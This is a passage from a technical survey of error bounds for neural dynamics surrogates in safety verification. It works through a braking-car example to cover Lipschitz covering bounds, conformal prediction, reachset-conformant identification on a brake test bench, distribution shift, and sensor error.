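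Knuth and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constant statistically. They draw many batches of paired points, record the steepest slope in each batch, and fit a distribution with a finite upper limit to those maxima. If the fit passes a standard test, they use the upper end of a confidence interval for that limit as the constant. This is more careful than taking the steepest slope seen, but the stated confidence holds only as the batches become infinitely large, and passing the test doesn't prove that a finite limit exists.

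If each measured response may be off by up to c, measurement noise raises the worst-case bound by c, because the residual compares the surrogate with a measurement rather than with the plant's true response. An error in the recorded state or input adds up to K times its size. The theorem of Wei and colleagues includes c, but the algorithm they used to compute the bounds in the table assumes exact measurements, so those bounds omit it.

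Wei and colleagues simulate Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, so strictly speaking no finite c exists. The noise is also large enough to matter. On the linear system, it has a standard deviation of 0.01 in states sampled 100 times a second. Without filtering, the difference formula that converts those states into rates of change would magnify this to about 0.95. They filter the data first, but filtering can distort the signal, and c must include any distortion too.

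Noise also makes the estimate of the constant unreliable. It can give two samples with the same input different outputs, and the slope between them is then infinite, so Knuth and colleagues assume that the plant is deterministic.

An unmeasured state has a similar effect, and more data of the same kind won't remove it. Suppose full braking reduces speed by 0.40 m/s per step with cold brakes and 0.30 m/s with hot ones, and the logs don't record temperature. The same d, v and u then lead to two different next speeds, and any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.05 m/s for at least one of them. The engineer can either install a temperature sensor and add temperature as a dimension of the grid, or include the whole spread in the error bound. The bound must then also allow for brakes hotter than any in the logs.

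### Where the samples run out

In the covering bound, r is the distance from the most isolated point of D to the nearest sample, so one hole in the data determines the bound for the whole domain. Leaving the hole out of D is often better. Knuth and colleagues drop training points where the model's error is unusually large, then build a "trusted domain" from balls around the remaining points. If a dropped point still lies inside one of these balls, its error counts toward the bound.

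Their planner then aims only for states at least the error bound ε inside the edge of the domain. The real system can miss its target by at most ε, so it stays in the domain. This enforces the domain premise during planning instead of checking it afterward. They tried the method on models of a quadrotor and a robot arm, and showed that when a planner uses the same learned dynamics without the bound, the system can stray from the plan and become unsafe.

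D contains inputs as well as states, and logs of ordinary driving cover combinations of the two poorly. People brake hard when they are close and fast, so the logs will have few examples of full braking at 50 m or of no braking at 10 m. A new controller might do either. Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, points out that a model trained on passive records of a controlled system also learns the existing controller's behavior, and will usually mispredict the effects of actions that controller does not normally take. Ghosh adds that the most informative states, such as faults, are the ones a prudent operator avoids. For a braking car these are near-collisions, which an engineer would have to stage on a test track.

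### When the equations are known

Sometimes the surrogate approximates equations that the engineer already has, perhaps because the network is easier to analyze. The error bound can then be proved with no sampling argument at all. The method of Mathiesen and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Divide the domain into boxes.
2. In each box, enclose the equations in a linear approximation plus an interval that contains everything the approximation leaves out.
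3. Ask a network verifier whether the network can be more than ε away from anything in that enclosure. If it can't, the box is certified.
4. If the verifier returns a suspicious point, evaluate the true equations there. Report the point if the error really exceeds ε, and otherwise split the box and try again.

For a seven-dimensional model of a low-thrust spacecraft, this check took 95 seconds on a desktop processor, while an older solver timed out after an hour. Running time varies a lot. Checking that a small network stays within 0.6 of a much larger one, both modeling a chaotic system with three variables, took 89 hours and about 3.5 million boxes. If some boxes fail, the engineer still knows where the surrogate is accurate and can exclude the failed boxes from D.

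Solvers can also help with training. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec et al., 2025) trains a network to represent a reachable set directly, for a system with known equations. A solver bounds how badly the network violates the equation that defines the set, over the whole domain, and any counterexamples go back into training. This focuses training on the worst errors, which may contribute little to an average loss.

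These proofs show that the network's one-step prediction is within ε of the equations. If the equations can be off by m from the real machine in one step, the network's one-step error relative to the machine is at most ε + m. A solver can establish ε in a few hours, but m still has to come from measurements, with the same problems of coverage, noise and hidden states.

### Error bounds in older reduced-order models

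Ghosh argues that engineers had better error bounds before they had neural dynamics models. A reduced-order model describes the state of a large physical system, such as the air temperature throughout a building, by the strengths of a few typical patterns. Researchers who used these models routinely derived a priori bounds, which give the maximum error of a prediction before anyone acts on it.

Ghosh's main example is a data center cooling controller from the early 2010s, which compressed about a hundred temperature readings into ten or fewer numbers. Within the range of its training data, the model's estimated error was a few percent. Outside that range, the error rose to roughly 10 percent, with larger deviations in places. The model's predictions were also not to be trusted beyond a time limit of some tens of seconds. The controller checked the error bound before it changed a setting.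 Ghosh holds that learned dynamics models have no accepted equivalent of this bound, and that the failure that should disqualify a model is a confident prediction outside its region of validity.

This seems right as a description of practice, but the contrast in principle is smaller than Ghosh suggests. The bounds of Wei and colleagues and of Knuth and colleagues also depend on how far a query is from the data, and an engineer can compute them in advance, though they rely on an estimated constant. The data-center model relied on constants too, measured in experiments at that one facility, and they didn't carry over to others. Its error figures held with high confidence, not certainty. Many of the classical bounds also compare the reduced model with the full equations, so they don't bound m.

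The older models did have a simple structure. Fitting a few linear patterns takes far less data than training a general network, and it is easier to tell when a new condition falls outside them. Ghosh acknowledges that linear patterns fail for strongly nonlinear behavior. Such behavior is often the reason for using a network.

### What papers on neural dynamics do about the error

Early work on safe control with neural dynamics mostly did not address the model's error. In *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wei and Liu (2021) use a solver to choose, at each step, a control that the network predicts to be safe. Their final method had no violations in 100 random collision-avoidance tasks with a simulated vehicle. The network itself simulated the vehicle in those tests, a choice they made to avoid model mismatch. They state that violations remain possible if the network departs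 from the true dynamics, and they leave that problem to future work. Because they had trained the networks on a known vehicle model, someone could have tried to prove a bound on the error.

*Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022) defines the system as the network's prediction plus zero-mean Gaussian noise, so it includes uncertainty but not model error as such. The method searches for a barrier function, which is small at the starting states, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and can rise only slightly per step on average. Such a function gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps.

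The resulting probability describes the noisy network. Zero-mean noise is a reasonable model of gusts or sensor jitter, but a poor model of surrogate error that always has the same direction. With the fading brakes, an error of 0.20 m/s per step adds up to about 5 m/s over 25 steps, whereas independent noise of the same size would typically add up to 1 m/s.

Huang and colleagues guarantee that a planned trajectory obeys the plant's dynamics if the planner has the true transition function. If the function is learned, they expect the trajectory to violate those dynamics in proportion to the learning error.

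Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, account for the identification error in their proof, although they prove stability rather than collision avoidance. They assume that the plant's equations are a weighted sum of functions from a known list, with unknown weights. Noise-free data determine the weights exactly if they are varied enough, and 50 samples were enough for a simulated magnetic levitation system. If the data contain disturbances of a known maximum size, Hu and colleagues keep every set of weights consistent with the data and require the controller to work for all of them.

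An engineer who knows the form of the car's dynamics can avoid collecting the large amount of data that the covering bound requires. If the braking car is known to lose speed at a constant rate plus a multiple of the brake command u, two exact measurements at different commands determine both coefficients, 2.53 and 5.40. The resulting equation holds at every speed and distance, including those where no one took measurements.

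The proof now covers the real car only if the list contains every function needed to describe it. If the brakes fade above 25 m/s and the list has no term for fading, the real car isn't among the models that the proof covers. Logs recorded below 25 m/s wouldn't reveal the omission, because the model would fit them perfectly. An engineer who suspects fading can add a term for it, since the method allows superfluous functions, but the data must then include enough hard braking at high speed to determine the term's weight.

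## Statistical evidence that the model covers the plant

The covering bound relies on an assumption about how the plant behaves between samples, which more samples can't prove. Statistical methods don't need that assumption, but they bound the probability that the error bound fails on a new drive rather than showing that it holds at every point.

*Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds of surrogate model. A δ-surrogate model is within δ of the system for every value of the system's parameters. A (δ, ε)-probabilistic surrogate model is within δ with probability at least 1 − ε when the parameters are drawn from a stated distribution. The paper proposes the weaker, probabilistic definition because models that satisfy the stronger one can be hard to obtain.

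Engineers calibrate a surrogate to support the weaker claim in two main ways. Conformal prediction measures the finished surrogate's error and widens its tube to match. Reachset-conformant identification adds uncertain terms to the surrogate's equations and makes them just large enough for the computed tube to contain every recorded run.

### Conformal prediction

Suppose an engineer has a trained surrogate of the braking car under its controller, plus 199 recorded drives not used to train it.

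1. For each drive, compare the predicted distance and speed with the measured ones at every step.
2. Divide each distance error by 0.5 m and each speed error by 0.2 m/s to make them comparable. The drive's score is the largest scaled error over the whole drive.
3. Sort the scores and take the 190th smallest. Suppose it is 1.4.
4. Widen the surrogate's tube by 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 m in distance and 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.28 m/s in speed at every step.

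A new drive from the same source as the 199 calibration drives then stays inside the widened tube from beginning to end with probability at least 0.95. Its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so with probability 190/200 it takes one of the lowest 190 places and is no larger than the 190th calibration score.

With m calibration drives and an allowed miss rate of ε, the engineer uses the score at position (m + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. If that position is greater than m, there are too few drives. A 95 percent guarantee therefore needs at least 19 drives, and a 99 percent one at least 99. The guarantee holds even if the surrogate is poor, but Fan and colleagues note that a poor surrogate leads to a wider interval.

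Taking the largest error over the drive requires far less data than calibrating each variable at each step separately and adding up the failure probabilities. The braking car has 2 variables at 238 steps, or 476 errors, so separate calibration would allow each error only 1/476 of the allowed 5 percent. That would take at least 9,519 drives instead of 19. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) make this comparison for a simulated quadcopter at a level of 99.99 percent in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*. They used 20,000 trajectories, and calculate that an earlier method that calibrates separately would have needed at least 24 million data points.

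Hashemi and colleagues also train the surrogate to reduce a high quantile of the score instead of the mean squared error, because large errors determine how far the tube has to widen. They learn the scaling factors at the same time.

The 0.7 m margin added at the end is based on calibration drives, unlike the fixed margin chosen by feel, which the induction did not justify. The drives measured the whole gap between prediction and reality, including whatever the controller did after the car left the predicted path. The margin is therefore valid only for the controller used in those drives.

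One can also score each drive by its largest scaled one-step error. With probability at least 0.95, every one-step error on a new drive then lies in the resulting set E. When this happens, the induction works for that drive, because it requires the error bound only at the states and inputs the car encounters.

### Reachset-conformant identification

The other approach starts with a model that predicts a single trajectory and adds bounded unknowns to its equations. For the braking car, the speed equation might become

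next v = v − 0.05 (2.53 + 5.40 u) + w, with |w| ≤ α

The engineer then looks for the smallest α for which the reachable sets contain every measurement. If one recorded car is 0.3 m/s faster than predicted after 15 steps, an α of 0.02 is enough to account for the difference, since 15 × 0.02 = 0.3. With several unknowns, a linear program chooses all the limits together to make the reachable sets as small as possible.

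This is a weaker requirement on the model than a one-step bound. Suppose the car's error was 0.05 m/s in step 10 and zero in every other step. The measurement at step 10 still lies inside the reachable set, because the set has widened by 0.02 m/s at each of the ten steps. Lützow and colleagues call reachset conformance a weaker relation between a model and a system than trace conformance or simulation conformance.

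In principle, conformance covers every behavior of the real system, but engineers can check only the behaviors they have recorded. For physical systems, Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, therefore define it over a series of test cases, in each of which the model's reachable set must contain the measured output. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* guarantees conformance only for the trajectories used in the identification, so a claim about any other trajectory, such as one from the next drive, needs a further argument.

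### The brake test bench

Lützow and colleagues supply such an argument for a brake system and try the method on real hardware. A hydraulic unit tracks a commanded pressure, and a caliper presses the pads against a disk. The resulting torque depends on the pressure and on friction, which varies with temperature, wear and surface contamination.

All eight test cases used the same disk and set of pads. Each began with 20 brakings to condition the surfaces. The bench then braked once from an equivalent speed of 100 km/h with a commanded pressure of 54 bar, while instruments recorded 100 time steps of 0.015 s. The cases differed in temperature and surface condition. In one, a water spray wetted the disk during the recorded braking, and in another the disk had corroded over several days of storage.

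They used six of the cases to set six uncertainties in a physics-based model. The resulting tube also contained both of the remaining cases. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because a model that covered only half of all future cases would pass such a test a quarter of the time.

Lützow and colleagues then treated the hydraulic unit as a black box and trained a network with 16 hidden neurons to predict the next pressure from the last ten measured pressures and the last ten commanded ones. They added 18 uncertainties to the network model: one at each hidden neuron, one at the network's output and one in the pressure measurement. The linear program set 16 of them to zero, leaving 1.74 at one hidden neuron and 0.34 in the measurement. With these two uncertainties, the reachable sets contained all eight recorded pressure curves. The sets were wider than those of the physics-based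 model, which Lützow and colleagues attribute to the network's approximation error.

### How many test cases the bound needs

Let p be the number of uncertainty parameters the engineer calibrates and n the number of test cases. Lützow and colleagues prove that

expected coverage ≥ 1 − p / (n + 1)

where coverage is the probability that a new case stays inside the reachable sets throughout. The result comes from scenario theory, which studies decisions based on a finite sample of constraints.

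It rests on a counting argument. If we add the new case to the n recorded ones and solve the linear program again, at most p of the n + 1 cases would change the solution if removed. If the new case isn't one of them, the program would find the same limits without it, so the model calibrated on the n recorded cases already contains it. Every case is equally likely to be one of those that change the solution, so the probability that the new case is one of them is at most p / (n + 1).

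For the hydraulic network, p is 18 and n is 8, so the bound is 1 − 18/9 = −1. A probability is never below zero, so the bound is uninformative. A useful bound requires the following numbers of cases.

| Calibrated parameters | 90% expected coverage | 95% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| 2 | 19 | 39 | 199 |
| 6 (physics-based brake model) | 59 | 119 | 599 |
| 18 (hydraulic network) | 179 | 359 | 1,799 |

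Lützow and colleagues say that eight cases are enough to demonstrate the workflow, but that a practically useful guarantee would require considerably more cases, with a wider range of conditions and varying input signals.

Although only two of the uncertainties are nonzero, p is still 18 because the same eight cases determined which two they were. The eight cases therefore don't support the 78 percent (1 − 2/9) that p = 2 would give. An engineer who chose the two locations in advance, perhaps from a pilot study, could use p = 2 and would need 199 new cases for 99 percent.

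The network was also trained on the same eight cases that were later used to determine its uncertainties, a problem that a larger n alone would not fix. Networks usually fit their training data better than new data, so the errors on these cases are probably smaller than the errors to expect on a ninth. The study's general recipe avoids this problem by taking the underlying model from physics or from an additional data set.

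The row for one parameter matches conformal prediction when the engineer uses the largest score. Standard conformal prediction uses part of the data to choose the shape of the prediction set and the rest to calibrate one threshold. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrates several shape parameters at once on all the data. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) proves that versions of conformal prediction and scenario optimization produce identical reachable sets when their settings match. The choice between the two methods therefore matters less than the number of parameters and the source of the test cases.

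### Joining separately calibrated models

The main theorem of the brake study is that if the model of each part of a system is reachset-conformant, then so is the model of the whole system. This holds for three kinds of connection between parts and any combination of them.

In a serial connection, the output of one part is the input of the next. The hydraulic model's pressure set contains the real pressure, so the friction model's input set does too, and its torque set contains the real torque. In a parallel connection, the parts share an input, and the set of combined outputs contains the real combination. In a feedback connection, a part's input depends on its own earlier outputs. The proof is then by induction over time, as for the surrogate tube, and it requires the input at each step to depend only on outputs from earlier steps.

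Lützow and colleagues connected the hydraulic network to a friction model with three uncertainties. The combined model predicted torque from the commanded pressure. Its tube contained the measurements but was wider than the tube of the friction model alone, which uses measured pressures.

The coverage bounds combine too. If the whole system leaves its tube, at least one part must have left its own, so the system's chance of leaving its tube is at most the sum of the parts' p / (n + 1). Calibrating all the parameters together on the complete system gives the same bound. For the combined brake model, the lower bound on coverage is 1 − 21/9, which is again below zero.

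Testing parts separately can save a lot of work, since three parts with four variants each require 12 studies instead of 64. But the bound holds only if each part's test cases resemble those that occur in the complete system. All eight brakings used the same commanded pressure, so the data don't include the hydraulic unit's response to the many command changes a neural controller would make during a stop in a car.

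### Exchangeability

The ranking and counting arguments both assume that the recorded cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent drives from the same distribution are exchangeable, but successive readings within a drive usually aren't, because each depends on the one before. The brake bench therefore provided eight cases, even though it recorded 800 pressure readings.

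Deliberately chosen tests raise a similar difficulty. Lützow and colleagues tested eight of the 96 combinations of temperature and surface conditions they count in their study. A new braking event is exchangeable with the tested ones only if its conditions come about in the same way as theirs did. The conditions on a customer's drive to work don't come about that way, however sensibly the tests were chosen.

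For the braking car, exchangeability can fail in several ways:

- A new controller brakes later than the old one. The car spends more time close to the obstacle at high speed, where the surrogate may be less accurate.
- The brake pads wear down. Errors tend to grow over the months, so later drives differ systematically from earlier ones.
- The engineer recorded all the drives in summer, and the next one is on ice.

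The tube may still be right under any of these, but the 95 percent figure no longer follows from the data. *When Environments Shift* (2026) makes the same point for planning around other moving agents, where calibration data from the training environment can't simply be reused if the agents behave differently in deployment.

Some methods reduce the dependence on the controller. A new controller or new starting states can change the score in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) only by changing the model error. If a linear model with additive noise describes the plant exactly, for example, that error doesn't depend on how the controller drives the plant. A neural surrogate's error usually does, because the network is more accurate in some regions than in others.

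Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, test how well a calibrated model covers a real robot's behavior at speeds not used for calibration. They had a robot arm strike a rigid surface at set speeds and calibrated the model on ten runs at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s. The model's reachable sets contained all the measurements from 15 further runs at three speeds in between. They did not contain the measurements at 0.25 m/s, where the larger contact force tilted the robot's mounting more than in any of the ten calibration runs.

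After Tang and Althoff added one run at 0.25 m/s to the data, the new model also contained the other runs at that speed. They also added one run from a second, larger robot to the original ten. The resulting model contained most of the second robot's measurements, but at 0.1 m/s some positions fell outside by less than 0.2 mm for about 0.05 s. These are good results for so few runs, but that number is too small to establish a high probability of coverage.

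### After a design change

The brake study directly tested the effect of a software change. Lützow and colleagues doubled the proportional gain of the hydraulic unit's own pressure controller, which makes it react twice as strongly to a given pressure error. They then recorded a ninth braking and compared it with the tube from the physics-based model, which they had calibrated before the change. Pressure built up faster than before, and the measured trajectory left the tube between 0.2 and 0.4 s.

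The disk, pads and caliper were the same as before. If a supplier made such a change in a software update, the carmaker's proof about the old model would still be correct, but the brakes would no longer behave as the model allows.

Lützow and colleagues keep the model's equations and update only its uncertainty set. The new set must contain the old one scaled by a factor λ and be large enough to explain the new data. If the system hasn't changed and the engineer just has more data, λ is 1. A λ of 0 discards the old data. They chose 0.99 because they had only one new case and did not expect the higher gain to reduce the uncertainty much. The limit on the pressure response grew from 1.30 to 1.71, and the limit on the torque reading from 0.27 to 0.73.

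The updated tube contains the ninth braking because a constraint in the linear program forced it to. A second braking at the higher gain would have tested the tube. With six parameters and only one case from after the change, the coverage bound is 1 − 6/2 = −2, which guarantees no coverage. Adding the old cases would not make the bound valid, because they aren't exchangeable with brakings at the new gain.

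When no measurements from after the change are available, Lützow and colleagues recommend enlarging the uncertainty set by a margin based on engineering judgment and rerunning the reachability analysis. They state that this comes without a statistical guarantee, and that restoring the guarantee requires enough measurements of the changed system.

### Paying for a stated shift

Sometimes the engineer knows that conditions will change and can bound how much. Hashemi and colleagues calibrate on a simulator and allow for a stated difference between the simulator and the real system. One way to measure this difference is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance is at most τ, an event with probability p in the simulator has probability at least p − τ in reality, so a distance of 0.15 reduces a 95 percent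 guarantee to 80 percent.

An engineer who wants 95 percent after the shift has to calibrate at a higher level. For a shift of 0.04 that level is 99 percent, which takes at least 99 drives. For a shift of 0.05 or more, no amount of calibration data is enough.

Hashemi and colleagues tested this by increasing the noise in simulated systems. In each case, they compared a threshold that allowed for the shift with one calibrated directly at the target level. The last two columns show how many of the shifted trajectories had scores within the threshold.

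| Simulated system | Stated shift | Target | With allowance | Without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quadcopter | 0.15 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter | 0.25 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Unstable oscillator | 0.225 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

Without the allowance, the threshold missed its target every time. Even so, the quadcopter's tubes contained all 10,000 shifted test trajectories with or without the allowance, probably because a tube built for a whole set of starting states has a lot of slack for any one of them. The oscillator's tube had less slack, and without the allowance it contained only 56.5 percent of the oscillator's shifted test trajectories.

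The guarantee depends on knowing τ. Hashemi and colleagues created the shifts themselves and checked their size with 300,000 trajectories. A carmaker with that many real drives could calibrate on them directly and wouldn't need an allowance for shift. With only a few real drives, it would have to set τ mostly by judgment.

That judgment is easier for some changes than for others. If an engineer calibrates in dry weather and 10 percent of later drives are in the rain, with nothing else different, the shift in total variation distance is at most 0.10. Worn brakes affect every drive, so if the old scores were tightly bunched and wear raises all of them slightly, the distance can be close to 1 even though the brakes have barely changed. The engineer only has to bound the shift in the scores, which is never larger than the shift in the trajectories, but that may not help much here.

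### What the 95 percent refers to

The 95 percent coverage from using the 190th of 199 scores is an average over both the new drive and the calibration drives. If many engineers each recorded 199 drives and followed the same procedure, some would happen to record unusually easy drives and get a tube that is too narrow. About one in 25 would get a tube that covers less than 92 percent of new drives, and none of them could tell this from their own data.

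A stronger statement is that, with 95 percent confidence, this particular tube covers at least 95 percent of new drives. To support it with 199 drives, the engineer has to use the 195th score instead of the 190th, and the minimum number of drives rises from 19 to 59. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* gives this stronger kind of guarantee, whereas the brake study bounds expected coverage, which is an average over calibration data sets. The distinction matters less with more data. With 10,000 calibration trajectories, a particular tube's coverage typically differs from the average by half a percentage point or less.

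*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* combines several of these probabilities. It trains a controller and a dynamics network together, uses 1,000 simulated trajectories to calibrate the network's error at a level of 90 percent, and then runs the reachability check from 2,000 new starting states. If the check succeeds for a fraction x of them, the paper's lower limit on the probability of safety is

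(x − 0.030) × 0.90 × 0.95

The 0.030 is a margin for having tried only 2,000 starting states, and the 0.95 is the confidence in that margin. Even if every check succeeds, the limit is 0.83. Trying more starting states would reduce the 0.030, but the other two factors depend on levels the engineer chooses.

In the cart-pole task, where a cart has to balance a pole, the method guaranteed safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, while none of the five comparison methods gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Two of those methods did about as well on some drone tasks, but only because the drone had learned to stay almost still.

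The theorem behind the formula assumes 90 percent coverage from every fixed starting state. Ordinary conformal prediction gives 90 percent on average over starting states, so the misses could all come from one difficult region. This gap is easy to repair here by adding the two chances of failure instead of multiplying the chances of success, which changes the result before the final factor from 0.873 to 0.970 − 0.10 = 0.870.

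Average coverage can hide total failure in one condition. If 5 percent of drives are on wet roads, a tube can fail on every wet-road drive and still have 95 percent coverage. An engineer who wants a guarantee for wet roads needs enough calibration drives on wet roads.

None of these methods supports a claim about every trajectory. If a fleet makes a million drives and the coverage is exactly 95 percent, we should expect about 50,000 drives to leave the tube. Most of those may still end safely, since a car can leave the tube without hitting the obstacle, but the coverage figure doesn't limit how far outside the tube a car can go.

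*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that run a system from random starting states and estimate the reachable set from where the runs end. It examines when an estimate that misses little probability is also close to every reachable state. It proves that, with enough samples, every reachable state can be within a distance r of the estimate if the set of starting states has no thin spikes, no part of that set is undersampled, and the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant L.

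The number of samples grows roughly as (e^(LT) / r)^n, where T is the time horizon and n is the number of state variables. With eight variables, halving r multiplies the number of samples by 256, as does lengthening the horizon by 0.7/L (0.7 seconds if L is 1 per second). Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows in the same way, so no estimate from independent random samples can avoid this growth in the worst case.

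Liu and colleagues then measured the growth on simulated robot arms. At the rates they observed, halving the error takes about 12 times as many samples for an arm with four state variables and about 65 times as many for one with eight. Choosing the starting states adaptively, to look for the edges of the reachable set, reduces these factors to about 7 and 23. The lower bound is for the worst system in a broad class, and they suggest that known physical structure, such as conservation of energy, might reduce the number of samples needed.

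## State estimates and sensor error

The error bounds so far describe how the plant responds to a known state and input, but the controller has only an estimate of the state, computed from sensor readings. The training logs also consist of sensor readings, and an onboard program uses readings to check whether the car is starting inside the verified set. Each of these uses needs its own premise, so a general assumption that the sensors are accurate is not enough. The start premise is that the true starting state is in the verified set. The sensing premise is that the error of the controller's estimate stays within a bound at every step. The third premise is that the training logs were accurate enough for the surrogate's error bound to hold for true states as well as recorded ones.

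Poor estimates can make a safe controller unsafe. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, simulated a car that keeps its lane behind another car, in 54 combinations of track, weather and controller. The controllers drove safely in all 54 when they received the true state. When they received estimates from image-recognition networks, they drove safely only under clear skies, and hit the other car or left the lane in the other 45 combinations.

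### Starting inside the verified set

Each cell of the braking benchmark is 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. Suppose the distance reading can be off by 0.4 m and the speed reading by 0.1 m/s. The true state may then lie anywhere in a box 0.8 m by 0.2 m/s, which can touch as many as six cells. The onboard program has to check that the verifier has passed every cell the box touches, so it will have to reject some safe starts close to the falsified cells.

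The program makes this check once. A car can start well inside the verified region and lose sight of the obstacle a second later.

### Sensor error in the training logs

Suppose the speedometer reads 5 percent high while the engineer records the logs. The surrogate learns that the car covers about 0.048 m per step for each m/s on the dial, although the car covers 0.05 m for each m/s of true speed. The surrogate still predicts distance correctly if the car uses the same speedometer on the road. If a mechanic then fits an accurate speedometer, the surrogate underestimates the distance covered at 15.3 m/s by 0.036 m per step, more than three times the 0.01 m allowed earlier.

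Random noise in the logs can bias the surrogate too. Suppose the true speeds in the logs have a standard deviation of 8 m/s, the recorded speeds carry independent noise of 0.5 m/s, and the brake commands are unrelated to speed. A least-squares line that predicts the next speed from the current one then has a slope of 64 / (64 + 0.25), or 0.996, instead of 1. For a car traveling 15 m/s faster than average, the predicted next speed is 0.06 m/s too low, three times the allowance. More logs from the same speedometer wouldn't reveal the bias, because the flatter line predicts better when its input is a noisy reading.

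### How readings go wrong

Averaging several readings reduces random noise, but it leaves a constant bias unchanged and adds delay. The average of the last five readings is effectively two steps old, or 0.1 s. A car approaching an obstacle at 15 m/s covers 1.5 m in that time, so the averaged distance is 1.5 m too long. Any other sensor delay has the same effect. The error grows with speed, and it is dangerous because it always makes the obstacle seem farther away than it is.

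If a reading doesn't arrive, the controller needs a substitute. *Adaptive Deep Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2024) runs a learned model forward from the last measured state and resets the estimate when measurements return. Holding the last value would be a poor choice, since a car at 15 m/s that is braking moderately travels about 7 m in half a second. With the earlier one-step allowances of 0.01 m and 0.02 m/s, and brakes that deliver exactly what the controller commands, running the model through ten missing readings adds at most 0.15 m and 0.2 m/s to the error of the last reading.

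The proof therefore needs a premise about the pattern of losses that gives the longest gap and the shortest run of good readings between gaps. "At most 1 percent of readings are missing" is too weak, because it permits a one-second gap as well as scattered single losses.

Some states don't appear in the sensor readings. A single camera image doesn't show speed, for example, and computing speed from successive distance readings can produce large errors. If each distance may be off by 0.4 m, two readings taken 0.05 s apart give a speed that may be off by 16 m/s. Akinwande and colleagues give their controller the true speed and estimate only the distance from images. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) also uses the true velocity and leaves estimating it from several images to future work. To apply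 either result to a physical machine, an engineer has to add an allowance for the speed sensor's error.

### Adding the error set to the tube

Once the engineer has limits on the sensor error, they can easily include it in the reachability computation. Everett and colleagues model each reading as a linear function of the state plus noise from an unknown distribution with known limits. Their method widens the box of states by the noise limits, computes linear bounds on the controller network over the wider box, and then substitutes the noisy reading into those bounds.

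For the braking car, let r be the distance reading, and suppose that within the widened box the controller's command satisfies

u ≥ 0.906 − 0.01 r

The reading is the true distance plus an error p, so

u ≥ 0.906 − 0.01 d − 0.01 p

With no error and d up to 30.6 m, the command is at least 0.60. If the error p can be anything between −2 and 2 m, the worst case is p = 2, and this lower bound drops to 0.58, the figure used in the earlier example. With more variables, the verifier picks the upper or lower noise limit for each one according to the sign of its coefficient. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) gives the formula.

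The verifier lets p take any value within its limits at every step, whatever its previous value. The tube therefore covers a constant bias of 2 m, random noise, and any mixture of the two, as long as no reading is off by more than 2 m. If the error is random and averages out, the tube is wider than it needs to be.

### Errors that depend on the route

A single limit for all states is often looser than necessary for some of them, because perception errors vary with the state. Waite and colleagues give the example of motion blur, which worsens with speed. They also note that worst-case limits on perception error may be impossible to obtain without unrealistic assumptions, so they use conformal calibration to get limits that hold with 95 percent probability over a whole run. They divide the state space into regions, each with its own limit, and the verifier applies the limit for whichever region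 the tube is in.

They tested this on a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill. With one limit for the whole state space, the largest reachable set over 90 steps had a size of 0.939. With a separate limit for each of seven regions chosen by a search algorithm, the size was 0.115. With limits that varied by time step instead of by region, it was 0.225. The seven-region computation took about five times as long as the time-step computation because the verifier has to follow separate branches when the reachable set overlaps several regions.

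If the error depends on the state, it also depends on the controller. *VISION-SLS* (2026) takes advantage of this by planning the route and the controller together. In one example, the planned route detours through an area where perception is accurate, which reduces uncertainty at the end. The safety guarantee still requires a valid upper limit on the perception error.

The same dependence can invalidate an error limit measured on drives that went well. A late detection puts the car closer to the obstacle at a higher speed than on any of those drives, and perception may be worse in that situation. Waite and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating on runs in which the controller acts on the estimates. Akinwande and colleagues recorded the frames for their camera model while the controller acted on the true state, so the frames don't include situations caused by perception errors.

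### Replacing the camera with a model

No usable equation predicts the image a camera will produce in a given state. One solution is a perception surrogate, a network that generates an image from a state. The verifier can then pass a box of states through the image generator, the perception network and the controller.

Akinwande and colleagues used this approach to decide all 10,000 cells of the grayscale braking benchmark. They verified 6,536 cells and found an unsafe simulated run in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 3,868 cells undecided. They used the image generator released with the benchmark, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

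This settles the benchmark, but the GAN is a poor copy of the camera. On held-out frames it scored 0.449 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical images. Akinwande and colleagues found that the GAN reproduces the overall brightness of the scene but loses its structure. Their own generator for color images scored 0.823, and with it they have so far verified 4,677 cells and falsified 3,498. They state that no formal guarantee relates their surrogate to the camera it replaces. The frames came from a driving simulator, so the scores measure similarity to a simulated camera.

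A generator also has to represent how images of the same state can differ. The GAN does this with four random inputs that have no physical meaning. The color generator has one extra input, the height of the sun. The proof covers every height from 0 to 90 degrees, but it doesn't cover fog or a dirty lens.

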